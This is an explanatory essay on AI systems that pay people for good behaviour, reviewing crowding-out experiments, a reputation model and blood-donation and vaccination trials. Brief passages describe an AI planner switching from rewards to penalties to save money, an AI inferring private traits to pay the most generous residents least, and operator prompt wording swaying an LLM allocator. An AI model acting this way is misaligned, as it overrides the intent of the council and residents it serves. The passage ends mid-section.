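# AI systems that pay people for good behaviour: the risks and the evidence

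## What it means for an AI to pay people for being good

Governments, charities and employers have long given people medals, vouchers, days off work and sometimes cash for helping others. An AI system can now run much of such a scheme by judging what people did, deciding how much each person gets, and changing the terms as results come in.

Suppose a town council gives an AI system £300,000 a year to reward neighbourly help. Residents report what they have done through an app. One woman writes that she drove the man next door to a hospital appointment and waited two hours to take him home, and she attaches a photo of the parking ticket. The system reads the report, gives it 20 points and pays her £1 a point. At the end of each month, it compares its payments with the reports it received and adjusts the rates. It raises the rate for lifts to hospital because few people offer them, and lowers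 the rate for raking leaves.

Economists call this kind of help *prosocial behaviour*, meaning acts meant to benefit others. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a research survey from about 2016, gives blood donation, beach cleaning and work in soup kitchens as examples. The driver may have acted from *intrinsic motivation*, the wish to do something for its own sake or because one thinks it right. Her £20 is a *reward*, meaning money, goods or a privilege that someone receives for what they did. The *allocator* decides who receives how much of a budget. It can be a person, a fixed rule or, as in this town, an AI system. The points are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the council cares about. The council wants old people to get to hospital, but it pays for reports that score well.

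### Four parts, and who controls them

The town's scheme has four parts, and different people can control each of them.

- The definition of good conduct. Lifts and shopping trips count; putting up posters for the mayor's party does not. The council writes this list.
- The measurement. The AI system turns a typed report and a photo into 20 points. Control lies with whoever writes its scoring instructions, and partly with the company that built the model.
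- The payment rule. The council can fix £1 a point by vote, perhaps with a monthly cap, or leave the rate to the system.
- The learning. The system changes the rates each month, but somebody has to tell it what to aim for: more reports, say, or fewer missed appointments.

Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, separated the first three parts in an experiment with American volunteers who wrote fundraising messages for a food bank. A good message was one that would raise money. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored some of the messages from 0 to 100, using the same written instructions as human raters. Volunteers in the paid groups earned one cent a point, plus $10 for a message among the 20 best. The researchers set the rate beforehand and did not change it, so no part of the scheme learned.

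The people who receive the money can also help decide where it goes. VeBetter (2025), a network that pays small sums in cryptocurrency for green habits, describes an app called Mugshot in which users photograph a reusable coffee mug, an AI system checks the picture, and the users get tokens. They can convert tokens into votes on which apps receive more reward money, so Mugshot users can vote to give more money to the app that pays them. VeBetter advertises this as an attraction, but in a town budget it would look more like a conflict of interest.

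A better argument for giving recipients a say over the definition comes from the debate on participation income, the economist Anthony Atkinson's idea of paying an income to people who do something socially useful, such as caring for a relative or volunteering. The Social Policy Association's *Participation Income Outperforms Basic Income as a Future Social Security Model* proposes that claimants help draw up the list of activities that count, so that it fits their lives and local area. A council that wrote the list without them could easily leave out the help that poorer residents already give each other.

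The payment rule is less secure than it looks when a language model applies it. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested language models as allocators and examined how far outside pressure could sway them. It put promises of reward, threats of penalty, appeals to group membership and appeals to values in the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), each pushing towards more equal shares. To the extent that such wording works, a contractor who can edit the prompt can change who gets what in the town without a council vote.

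Control over the learning matters most in the long run, because learning can change the payment rule. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on AI systems that act as a "social planner", the economist's term for a player who sets the rules of exchange for everyone else. Researchers chose whether to train these planners to aim for equality, the group's total earnings, or the votes of the people under the rule, and they decided whose votes to collect. In one of these studies, a planner could reward or penalise artificial players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. The planner first learned to reward cooperation. As cooperation spread, the rewards became expensive, and the planner switched to punishing players who defected. A council that wanted to use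 only rewards would have to build that limit into the system, because a system that learns to save money may switch to penalties if they are cheaper.

### Acts, scores and outcomes

If the town paid a flat £10 for every lift to hospital, it would be paying for an act. Several real schemes do this. In the English city of Hull, BetterPoints runs an app under the city council's logo that gives people points for walking, cycling and taking public transport. The app can track journeys automatically, and users can spend or donate their points.

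A closer match to the invented town is a scheme in the southern Chinese city of Guangzhou. Liang (2026) reports in *参与基层治理可获积分* ("Earn points by taking part in local governance") that on 28 July 2026 the Jiangnanzhong subdistrict launched an app that gives residents points for visiting old people who live alone, tidying shared bicycles, reporting safety hazards and making useful suggestions. Ten local businesses supply the rewards. A hundred points buy a piece of handicraft, 200 buy a haircut, a coffee or lunch at the canteen for the elderly, and 300 buy an hour's trial session of childcare. Liang does not mention the scheme using AI.

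Paying for a score means basing the reward on a number that sums up the quality of an act or a record of many acts. The invented town and the food-bank experiment both did this. The Guangzhou app does too, giving the title "Neighbourhood Star" once a year to residents near the top of its points ranking. Residents there also earn points for donated goods, in proportion to their value, so someone with money can climb the ranking without visiting anyone. Some Chinese cities have attached penalties as well as privileges to a resident's civic score.

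Paying for an outcome means paying for a change in somebody's life. A town might pay someone when their neighbour stops missing appointments or reports being less lonely. The change can also be in the life of the person who gets the money. *Proposal for a Form of Conditional Supplemental Income*, a post on an internet forum, describes a future in which machines do nearly all work, everyone has a basic income, and people earn extra credits for overcoming fears, losing their temper less easily or becoming excellent at an art or a sport. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, has planned a trial in which a language model spends a budget on whatever participants would find most meaningful.

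Acts are the easiest of these to check, but outcomes are closer to what people want, so it is hard to choose between them. Outcomes arrive late and have many causes. The man next door may keep his appointments because his daughter moved back. But paying for acts can miss their purpose, as when a town pays for the number of visits and gets many short ones. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, studied mathematical models in which an institution rewards cooperators or punishes defectors. They found a systematic gap between the incentives that produce cooperation at the lowest cost or most often and the incentives that leave the population best off. The agents in these models are designed to be self-interested, so we can infer little about real neighbours from the size of the gap, but the risk that incentives for cooperation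 won't leave people best off still applies.

### What AI adds to an old practice

First, AI makes it less expensive to judge good behaviour. To get human ratings of the food-bank messages, Abel and colleagues recruited 1,000 people, each of whom read ten messages. A language model can score every message from one page of instructions. It can also score photos and interviews about how a person's life is going, which no council could afford to have clerks read by the thousand. Until recently, a scheme that rewarded thousands of small kindnesses had to count something crude, such as hours or attendance. Now it can try to judge how good each one was. These judgements can still be wrong, and VeBetterDAO's *Security Considerations*, a guide for people who build apps on the VeBetter network, advises them to have the AI state its confidence in each photo check and to pass doubtful cases to a person.

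The second is payment set person by person. This can be fairer. One planner that Tacchetti and colleagues describe learned to pay players according to what they gave relative to what they had, so that a poor player who gave everything was not rewarded less than a rich one who gave a fraction. A less comfortable example is the AI planner in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), which watches simulated agents, infers private traits it cannot observe directly, and sets incentives to raise their total returns. Applied to a town, the same technique could identify who needs £20 to drive a neighbour to hospital and who would do it for nothing. A system told to stretch its budget would then pay the most generous residents least.

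Third, an AI allocator can revise the rule constantly, while committees revise rules slowly and on little evidence. In simulations of groups that draw on a shared resource, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) found that an allocation rule that adapts to the state of the group did better than fixed rules. Being able to switch between rules helps because equal shares can weaken the incentive to contribute, and shares in proportion to contribution can preserve an early advantage.

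Tacchetti and colleagues describe a problem with constantly revising the rule. If the planner and the people learn at about the same speed, the rule always fits how people behaved some time ago, and the process may never settle. People who know that their behaviour trains the next rule may also change how they act to influence it. Residents of the town could stop offering hospital lifts for a month to push up the rate.

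### The case for paying

Most arguments for such payments start from a shortage. Blood banks run low and charities lack volunteers because helping takes the helper's time and effort. A survey in IZA World of Labor concludes that rewards can close part of that gap. Studies of actual behaviour mostly find that people help more when offered a reward, that the effective rewards are mostly inexpensive, and that organisations can use them to direct help to when and where it is lacking. The survey also warns that results from one setting do not transfer easily to another.

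Another argument concerns work that markets don't pay for, especially care. The computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee proposes a "social investment stipend". Strategic Finance's *A New AI Social Contract* quotes him defining it as a decent government salary for people who spend their time on activities that make society kinder and more creative. In an essay excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Artificial intelligence will result in loss of jobs*, Lee lists these activities as care work, community service and education, and calls a universal basic income a mere "economic painkiller".

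Lee would fund the stipend from the wealth that AI creates. The third strand of the case is that if machines do most of the paid work, people will need some other claim on that wealth. Many who accept this want the money to come without conditions. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a tax-funded basic income if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI now prefers to give citizens a stake in AI-driven wealth. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) makes proposals that the company calls exploratory. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reports that they include a Public Wealth Fund for every citizen, and the news site The Decoder reports that they also include routes into childcare and elder care for people who lose their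 jobs to AI. That last proposal would reward care in the ordinary way, by employing carers, without scoring how good they are.

The need to share out wealth does not by itself justify paying only people who behave well. Making the payment conditional has to be justified separately, either because it produces help that would otherwise be missing or because it is good for the people who meet the condition. One reader who replied to the forum proposal for conditional income said that an unconditional income should cover people's basic living, with incentives paid on top.

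### Three worries

The first worry is that payment displaces the wish to help. Researchers call this *crowding out*, a fall in intrinsic motivation caused by a reward or penalty. It reduces the total amount of help only if it outweighs the money's direct incentive. A woman who had volunteered for 20 years spoke approvingly of points to Liang, saying that she used to help purely out of warm-heartedness and that with points every contribution is now clearly seen.

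The second is *gaming*, in which people, or the officials who run a scheme, raise the proxy without producing the good it stands for. VeBetterDAO's guide says that it is very hard to stop false claims without also hurting honest users, and that the practical aim is often to slow cheats down until cheating is no longer worth the effort.

The third is a loss of autonomy. People paid according to a measure of goodness may arrange their lives around it and stop asking what they themselves think is good. This is more worrying when more of their income depends on the measure. The reader who wanted subsistence to stay unconditional also raised the idea of withholding a large part of AI's wealth from people so that it could be used to motivate them.

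No society-wide system of this kind exists, and the evidence on all three worries is incomplete. Tacchetti and colleagues report that AI-designed social rules are largely at the proof-of-concept stage and that researchers in the field consider them unready for real use. The food-bank experiment used an AI judge and paid real cash, but it followed a fixed rule and involved only one short task. Planners that learn have mostly been tested with simulated agents or with people playing for coins, and the apps that pay for neighbourly acts in everyday life do not use a learning system to allocate payments. Research on the oldest worry, that payment weakens people's wish to help, began with payments made by people, decades before any of these systems existed.

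## Experiments in which payment reduced helping

In 1970 the social scientist Richard Titmuss published *The Gift Relationship*, which compared the American practice of paying for blood with the British practice of relying on unpaid donors. According to IZA World of Labor, his two main claims were that payment attracts poorer people, who need the money and are more likely to carry diseases such as hepatitis, and that it puts off people who would have given out of kindness. If he was right, a country that starts paying could end up with less usable blood.

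Economists were sceptical of Titmuss's argument. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, who reviewed 50 experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), think this doubt was reasonable at the time, because there was little hard evidence that kindness or duty had much influence on economic behaviour. There was even less evidence, in Titmuss's book or elsewhere, that money would weaken these motives.

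The psychologist Edward Deci found a similar effect in people who solved puzzles. *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) describes his 1971 experiment, in which college students played with a puzzle called Soma in three sessions. In the second session only, Deci paid one group for solving it. In the third, the students who had been paid spent less time on the puzzle than the others did. Deci concluded that the money had reduced their intrinsic motivation. In later experiments, motivation did not fall when people got a fixed sum however well they did, or when they heard about the reward only afterwards, and praise increased it.

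In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They concluded that tangible rewards reduce intrinsic motivation when people expect them and have to do something to get them. Judy Cameron and David Pierce, who had published their own meta-analysis in 1994, thought that the harm occurs only under narrow conditions that teachers and employers can easily avoid. The two groups disagreed partly about whether to include boring tasks, for which people have little intrinsic motivation to lose. Behaviourists had also objected in the 1970s that most of the experiments gave a reward only once, which reveals little about what happens when rewards continue for months. That objection matters for a town that would pay its residents every month. The experiments also mostly measured whether people kept doing something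 enjoyable after the reward had stopped, not whether they helped anyone.

### Late parents and charity collectors

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents had to collect their children by four in the afternoon, and when they came late, a teacher had to stay behind. After counting late parents for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents there paid 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child they collected more than ten minutes late, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. After 12 weeks, the centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

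The number of late pickups roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. These are the weekly averages per centre:

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Ten centres is a small sample, but lateness rose at all six centres with the fine, and each of them had a larger increase than any of the other four. If the fine had made no difference, the chance of a random draw producing that split would be 1 in 210.

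Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations for the rise in lateness and say that their data cannot rule out either. One is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Before the fine, a teacher who stayed behind was doing the parents a favour, and parents felt they shouldn't exploit it. Once the teacher's time had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked. The other explanation is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were often late. The contract did not mention this, so they may have feared that the centre would expel their child. When the centre announced a small fine, they learned that nothing worse was likely to happen. This second explanation works even if every parent is perfectly selfish, so the best-known experiment on crowding out may not be an example of it.

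The information account also explains the last four weeks more easily, because parents who had learned that the centre was lenient still knew it after the fine ended. The researchers had to add an assumption, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," to explain those weeks by a change in meaning.

Gneezy and Rustichini's earlier paper describes an experiment closer to the town that pays for neighbourly acts, because it tested a payment for help and not a fine for a lapse. On certain days each year, Israeli secondary-school students go from door to door in pairs to collect for charities. The researchers divided 90 pairs into three equal groups. They told every pair how important the cause was and that the amount each pair collected would be made public. They also promised the pairs in one group 1% of what they collected and those in another group 10%.

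Pairs who got no pay collected 239 shekels on average, those on a 1% commission collected 154, and those on 10% collected 219. The larger commission recovered most of the loss, but those pairs still collected less than the unpaid ones. At 1%, the average pair earned only about a shekel and a half to share.

The evidence for the drop is weaker than its fame suggests. If payment had no effect, a gap as large as the one between the unpaid pairs and those on 1% would turn up about one time in ten (p = 0.098), while researchers usually require less than one in twenty. Much of the gap came from pairs who hardly tried. Nine of the 30 pairs on 1% brought back nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs. When Gneezy and Rustichini left out everyone who collected less than 100 shekels, the averages were 282 without pay, 247 on 1% and 269 on 10%, and the differences were no longer statistically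 significant. But giving up is part of the effect, and a charity loses money when its collectors stay at home. The ten best pairs in each group also differed, averaging 439 shekels without pay and 316 on 1%.

The same paper reports a test in which 160 university students answered 50 questions like those in an IQ test. Students who earned nothing per answer got 28.4 right on average, those who earned a tenth of a shekel per answer got 23.1, and those who earned one shekel got 34.7. The dip at low pay is similar, although answering test questions is not a form of helping.

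The researchers then asked other students to predict the effect, and most got it wrong. In the charity version, 25 students each earned 5% of what one pair had collected. They could choose a pair from the unpaid group, or give up a fifth of their share to choose one from the group paid 1%. Nineteen gave up the money for a paid pair. An official who designs a reward scheme by intuition could easily make the same mistake.

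### Blood donors in Gothenburg

More than 30 years after Titmuss's book, nobody had tested his claim about blood except with a questionnaire. Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), ran an experiment with 262 students in Gothenburg, Sweden, who had not given blood in the previous five years. After a nurse spoke to the students about donation, the researchers divided them at random between three rooms. In each room, they could agree to take the health examination that everyone in Sweden has to pass before giving blood. One group got no payment. The second got 50 kronor (about $7). The third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

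| | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor, to keep or give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students who agreed | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women who agreed | 52% | 30% | 53% |

About a third of the men agreed in every group. The fall among women was large and statistically significant, but the fall among all students was not, so the experiment alone can't show that payment puts off people in general.

The split by sex also needs caution. Mellström and Johannesson had not planned to look for it, and they write that their study was too small to test it well. When researchers compare several subgroups after the fact, one will often show an effect by chance. The difference between women's and men's responses was only borderline statistically significant. But the pattern among women appeared in all three groups of students in the study, from medicine, business and teacher training.

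The study measured whether students agreed to an examination, and the researchers could not follow individual students to see who gave blood. Of all the people examined in those time slots, three-quarters of whom came from the experiment, 78% donated within a year, so agreeing to the examination was a fairly good sign that a student intended to donate. The ethics committee had required the researchers to announce that the study was about attitudes to blood donation, which probably attracted students who already cared about it. That could make the fall larger than it would be among people who had never thought of donating.

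The option to give the fee to a cancer charity adds almost nothing for someone who only cares about doing good, since anyone who received 50 kronor could have donated it the next day. But ticking the charity's box lets a person show that she did not come for the money. Of the 39 students who agreed under this option, 29 gave the fee away. This points to *image motivation*, the wish to be seen, by others or by oneself, as a good person.

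### Why a payment can put people off

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes sort the experiments they reviewed by the most likely cause. In about half of them, the payment or penalty seemed to change what kind of situation people thought they were in. People behave differently in a shop than at a friend's house, and an offer of money makes a situation seem more like a shop. In a study by James Heyman and Dan Ariely, people said how willing they would be to help a stranger load a sofa into a van. A small payment made them much less willing than no payment, and a moderate one made them more willing. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the presence of money, apart from its amount, lowered willingness by 27%.

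People can also infer from a payment what the person offering it thinks of them. In the clearest experiment, Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach gave one German student money to send to another. They tripled whatever she sent, and the second student decided how much to return. In one version, the sender could threaten a fine if the other student returned less than she asked for. For any given amount sent, students returned less when threatened with a fine, and more when the sender could have threatened one but chose not to. Only a third of the senders gave up the threat, but they earned 50% more than those who used it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found signs in 29% of the experiments that an incentive had given people a bad impression of the person in charge.

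Something similar may have happened in a real workplace. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department ended unlimited paid sick leave and announced that it would dock the pay of firefighters who took more than 15 sick days a year. Sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431 in a year. Anger at being distrusted is a plausible reason for the increase, but there was no comparison group, so this is only an anecdote.

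Other people dislike rewards because rewards make them feel controlled. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children under two eagerly helped an adult to reach a dropped or distant object, but helped 40% less often after being rewarded with a toy. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes read this as a loss of autonomy, in which the toy turned helping from the child's own idea into a way of complying. They see the same cause in about a quarter of the experiments. A child who has come to expect a toy might also stop helping when none appears, even without feeling controlled.

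Payment makes it harder to tell whether someone acted from kindness. If a woman drives her neighbour to hospital for nothing, everyone can see that she is kind, but if the council pays her £20, they can't be sure of her motive, and over time she may become unsure of it too.

These causes call for different remedies. A council could deal with distrust by letting residents help write the rules, and with spoiled evidence by letting them give the money away. But Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn that few researchers designed their studies to separate the causes, and the percentages above overlap because many results fit several explanations.

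### A model of kindness, greed and reputation

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole worked out the idea of spoiled evidence mathematically. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), suppose that each person chooses how much to help by adding up five things. With *h* for hours of help and *r* for the reward per hour, they are:

- Intrinsic value, *g* × *h*. The number *g* is how much she values an hour of helping for its own sake.
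- Money, *m* × *r* × *h*. The number *m* is how much she cares about money.
- The cost of effort, *C*(*h*), which counts against helping. Each extra hour is harder to spare than the one before.
- A reputation for generosity, *A* × (other people's estimate of *g*). The number *A* is how much she wants to look generous.
- A reputation for greed, *B* × (other people's estimate of *m*), which also counts against helping. The number *B* is how much she wants to avoid looking greedy.

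She therefore chooses the *h* that makes this sum as large as possible:

*gh* + *mrh* − *C*(*h*) + *A* × estimate of *g* − *B* × estimate of *m*

Other people see how much she helps and what she gets for it, but they have to guess *g* and *m*. Without a reward, only generous people help a lot, so each hour of help is good evidence of a high *g*. With a reward, people who love money help too, so an hour of help is weaker evidence of generosity and stronger evidence of greed. The model also covers acts that nobody else sees, because "other people" can include her own future self, who remembers what she did better than why she did it.

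Bénabou and Tirole solve the model for the case in which *g* and *m* vary independently across people, each following a bell curve. If the cost of effort is *h*²/2, the average amount of help is:

average *g* + (average *m* × *r*) + *A* / (1 + *θ*²*r*²) − *Bθ*²*r* / (1 + *θ*²*r*²)

Here *θ* is the spread of *m* divided by the spread of *g*. A high *θ* means that people differ much more in how they feel about money than in how generous they are, so observers have more to learn about greed.

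Suppose that average *g* is 3, average *m* is 1, *A* and *B* are both 1, and *θ* is 3, as in one of Bénabou and Tirole's illustrations. The units are arbitrary, but we can think of the result as hours a month.

| Reward per hour | Intrinsic value | Money | Reputation for generosity | Reputation for greed | Average help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | +1.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −1.4 | 2.4 |
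| 1 | 3 | 1 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | +0.0 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

A reward of 0.5 adds half an hour of help through money but takes away about two hours through reputation. A reward of 2 removes nearly all the credit for generosity, so little more can be lost, and the money outweighs that loss. In this example, the reward has to exceed about 1.6 before people help more than they would for nothing.

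An AI system that learns the best payment rate by trial could easily miss this effect. If it started at 0.5 and moved up to 1, it would record a one-third rise in help and count the change as a success. Without data on how much people helped when unpaid, it could not detect that both rates produced less help than no payment.

The dip depends heavily on the assumptions. If nobody cares about reputation, average help rises with the reward, from 3 to 3.5 to 4 to 5. If *θ* is 1 instead of 3, help falls only from 4 to 3.9 at a reward of 0.5 and returns to 4 when the reward reaches 1. The model shows that payment can reduce helping among people who act rationally, but we can't tell from it how often this happens, because nobody knows these numbers for a real town.

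Bénabou and Tirole also point out that the loss of reputation is sharpest where helping stops being a sacrifice and starts to be profitable, which need not be near zero pounds. In a laboratory, any payment is a profit because people have already given up their time, but in ordinary life helping becomes profitable only once the payment covers the value of that time. A driver who spends two hours at the hospital and values her time at £10 an hour would reach that point at £20, which is what the imagined town pays. Experiments with payments of a few coins may therefore have tested the wrong range.

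Publicity can replace money as a reward, but it has a similar problem. When some people care about their image much more than others, observers start to suspect that public good deeds are done for show. In one version of the model, once good deeds are highly visible, the benefit of publicity grows only with the cube root of their visibility, so a town would have to make them eight times as visible to double the benefit. A public ranking of helpful residents would probably get most of its effect from the first increases in visibility.

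Bénabou and Tirole call the match between their model and the Swedish results striking. If women care more than men about appearing generous, they should help more without pay, their willingness should fall more when they are offered a fee, and it should recover when they can give the fee away. The experiment found all three. But the assumption about women was introduced to explain the result, and nobody measured it separately. The model also doesn't explain the last weeks in Haifa. In the model, people respond only to the current reward, so their behaviour should return to what it was once the reward or fine is removed.

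### When money and kindness add up

Economists traditionally assume that a payment adds to people's other motives without changing them. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this *separability*. It holds if a person's wish to help stays the same whether or not they are paid, and however much they are paid. The payment's total effect is then the same as its direct effect as an incentive. With crowding out, payment weakens the wish to help, so the total effect is smaller than the direct effect but can still be positive.

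A bonus can increase contributions and still crowd out kindness. Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala ran a game in which 192 German students decided how much to put into a common fund. Without a bonus, they gave 37 units on average, 12 more than a selfish player would have given. When the researchers offered a high bonus to the largest contributor, the best choice for a selfish player rose to 50. The students gave 53, so the bonus raised contributions by 16 units but reduced the part that came from goodwill from 12 units to 3. A low bonus hardly changed contributions.

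The people running most real schemes would never notice this. A council can count how many lifts residents give before and after it starts to pay, but it can't easily find out how many they would have given if their goodwill had stayed intact. If the total goes up, the council will probably be satisfied. The loss of goodwill would matter later, if the money ran out or people stopped giving help that earns no points.

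Money and kindness can also strengthen each other, as Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found in 31% of the experiments. Juan Camilo Cárdenas asked Colombian villagers to play a game about a shared natural resource, like the forests and fisheries such villagers depend on. With no penalty, they took 44% less than the amount that would have earned each of them the most. When they risked a small fine, they took 55% less than the amount that would have been most profitable given the fine. Raising the fine made almost no difference. Cárdenas thinks that the fine, whatever its size, worked as a reminder that everyone had a stake in the resource. In other experiments, penalties strengthened cooperation when the players themselves paid to fine those who contributed nothing.

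In the German experiment, the sender who threatened a fine stood to gain from it personally, and the people she threatened reacted badly. The Colombian fine, by contrast, protected something the villagers shared. The games differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people respond to what they think an incentive is for.

The effect of payment also depends on who receives it. Several studies in Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's review measured people's generosity separately and found more crowding out among the generous, which makes sense because they have more generosity to lose. A short research summary, *Extrinsic rewards and crowding-out of prosocial behaviour*, reports that rewards can either raise or lower behaviours such as recycling, depending on the size of the reward and how motivated people already were. Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don't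 pay the highly motivated too much*, note two well-known rules in the literature that contradict each other: pay enough or don't pay at all, and pay, but not too much. They ran an experiment with members of the public to test whether starting motivation could explain the conflict. If it does, a flat rate across a town would be a poor choice, because the rate that gets a reluctant resident to help might put off one who has helped for years.

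### Replications, and what happens when payment stops

Another study of fines for late pickup found the opposite of the day-care result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction* ("Building a penalty"), studied 32 after-school centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began to fine late parents in January 2013. Late pickups fell by 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The study compared one year with the next and did not randomly assign centres to use the fine, so something else may have contributed. Lateness was also rare to begin with, at about 0.6% of pickups.

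Deschamps and Pénin give three reasons for the difference from Haifa. Parents took part in a working group that helped design the fine. The town justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff, and said little about the cost. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, with expulsion as a last resort. Parents in Haifa, by contrast, may have concluded from their small fine that the centre would never expel a child for lateness. Because the French town did all of this at once, we can't tell which part explains the different result.

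In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. People expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and they judged lateness no less harshly. This is weaker evidence than the original study, because participants only imagined the fine and had no child waiting. Together with the French result, though, it suggests that fines do not generally increase lateness. The Haifa result probably depended on the fine being small, flat and imposed without discussion.

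IZA World of Labor makes the broader criticism that studies with negative results mostly recorded what people said they would do, often face to face with a researcher. Studies with positive results, it says, recorded what people did without knowing that anyone was watching. Someone who thinks it shameful to take money for a good deed may tell an interviewer that payment would put her off, but still take the money. This is a fair objection to the questionnaires, including a well-known Swiss one in which people became less willing to accept a nuclear waste site nearby when the researchers mentioned compensation. It partly applies to the Swedish experiment, where students did go to the hospital but knew that researchers were interested in their attitudes. It does not apply to the Haifa parents, who actually came late and did not know about the study.

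The founding experiments also give little evidence about whether the harm lasts. Haifa is the most worrying case, since lateness stayed high after the fine ended, but the researchers stopped counting four weeks later. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found an effect that outlasted the incentive, or another sign that people had learned new preferences, in 18% of the experiments. They suggest that in a society that relies heavily on payment, people may come to believe that others act only for money, and then copy what they think is normal. That process would take years or decades, so an hour-long experiment can give only a hint of it.

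Lasting harm would be a serious problem for an AI allocator that changes its rates every month, because trial and error works best when a bad trial can be undone. If one month of badly chosen payments changes how residents think about helping, returning to the old rate won't restore the old behaviour, and the system would have damaged the behaviour it was trying to measure. Blood donation gives some reason to think that this is not the usual outcome. IZA World of Labor reports that in the studies that followed donors over time, people did not give less after a reward ended than they had before it began.

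## Field trials of paying for blood donation and vaccination

In *Blood and platelet donors needed now*, an appeal for June 2026, the American Red Cross offered a $15 gift card to people who came to give blood. Bookings had dropped sharply, and the national supply had fallen by several thousand units in a week. Such small rewards have been common at American blood drives for years, so economists can study how they affect real decisions about whether to donate.

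### Rewards at blood drives

Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012), in *Will There Be Blood?*, analysed nearly 14,000 Red Cross drives, only some of which offered rewards, and ran a field experiment on donors who did not know they were in one. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them more. They summed up the wider evidence in *Science* in 2013. According to IZA's *Economic incentives increase blood donations without negative consequences*, they counted 19 rewards tested on real donors in the United States, Argentina, Switzerland and Italy. Eighteen increased donations, and the other, a free cholesterol test, had no effect.

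Small rewards do not work everywhere. In Argentina, Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues tested information, social rewards and economic rewards of different values (*The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*). Only the more valuable economic rewards brought in more blood.

Titmuss had also warned that payment would attract donors with diseases. IZA World of Labor reports some support for this in surveys, where the people most interested in a reward were more likely to report illnesses or behaviour that would disqualify them. But at real blood drives, the share of ineligible donors did not rise in the American study, and the blood collected in Argentina was as safe and usable as before.

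One likely reason is that most Red Cross rewards go to everyone who turns up, including people whom the nurses send home or whose blood later fails a test, so nobody has to lie about their health to get a gift card. The results therefore don't show that it would be safe to pay cash only for blood that passes. Unlike the Red Cross, the imagined town pays only for reports that score well, which gives residents a reason to embellish them.

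Payment also seems to work best on people who were not very keen to donate. Goette and Stutzer, in *Blood Donations and Incentives*, followed more than 10,000 previous donors for three months and offered some of them a lottery ticket. Donations rose mostly among the less motivated donors and did not fall below normal after the offer ended.

In Italy, the law gives employed blood donors a paid day off. *Time for Blood* (Lacetera and Macis, 2012) found that donors who lost their right to the day off still gave more often than they had before gaining it. They may have formed a habit. In Haifa, by contrast, parents kept coming late after the fine ended.

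An earlier paper on the Red Cross experiment, *Rewarding Altruism?* by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, found that people who received a surprise reward were less likely to donate afterwards than people who received nothing. The reward brought in no extra blood, since people learned of it only after they had arrived, and it seems to have reduced their goodwill. An AI allocator that tried out unannounced bonuses could do the same harm.

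Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found that a substantial proportion of the increase in donors at drives with rewards came from people who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive that offered nothing, and that more valuable rewards drew more people away. Donors in northern Ohio also shifted their donations to times when rewards were on offer, according to IZA World of Labor. However, some people who heard about a reward told their friends, which increased donations in ways that a simple count would miss. After accounting for these effects, the rewards still produced a net gain.

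An AI system that compared two neighbourhoods could easily misread such figures. If it doubled the rate it paid for lifts to hospital in one and drivers came over from the other, it would find a large difference between the two and might raise the rate everywhere. Much of the apparent gain would then disappear, because no neighbourhood could attract drivers from another by paying more.

### Paying people to get vaccinated

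Vaccination is less purely prosocial than giving blood, because it protects the recipient as well as other people. Critics of paying people to get vaccinated still had the same worry about crowding out, and they also worried that a payment might make the vaccine look dangerous.

Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (2021), tested payments for vaccination in a trial of 8,286 Swedes aged 18 to 49 as the vaccine became available to their age groups. They offered 1,131 of them 200 kronor, about $24, for getting vaccinated within 30 days. A control group of 2,778 got only reminders. The researchers checked everyone's vaccination status in national records rather than relying on self-reports.

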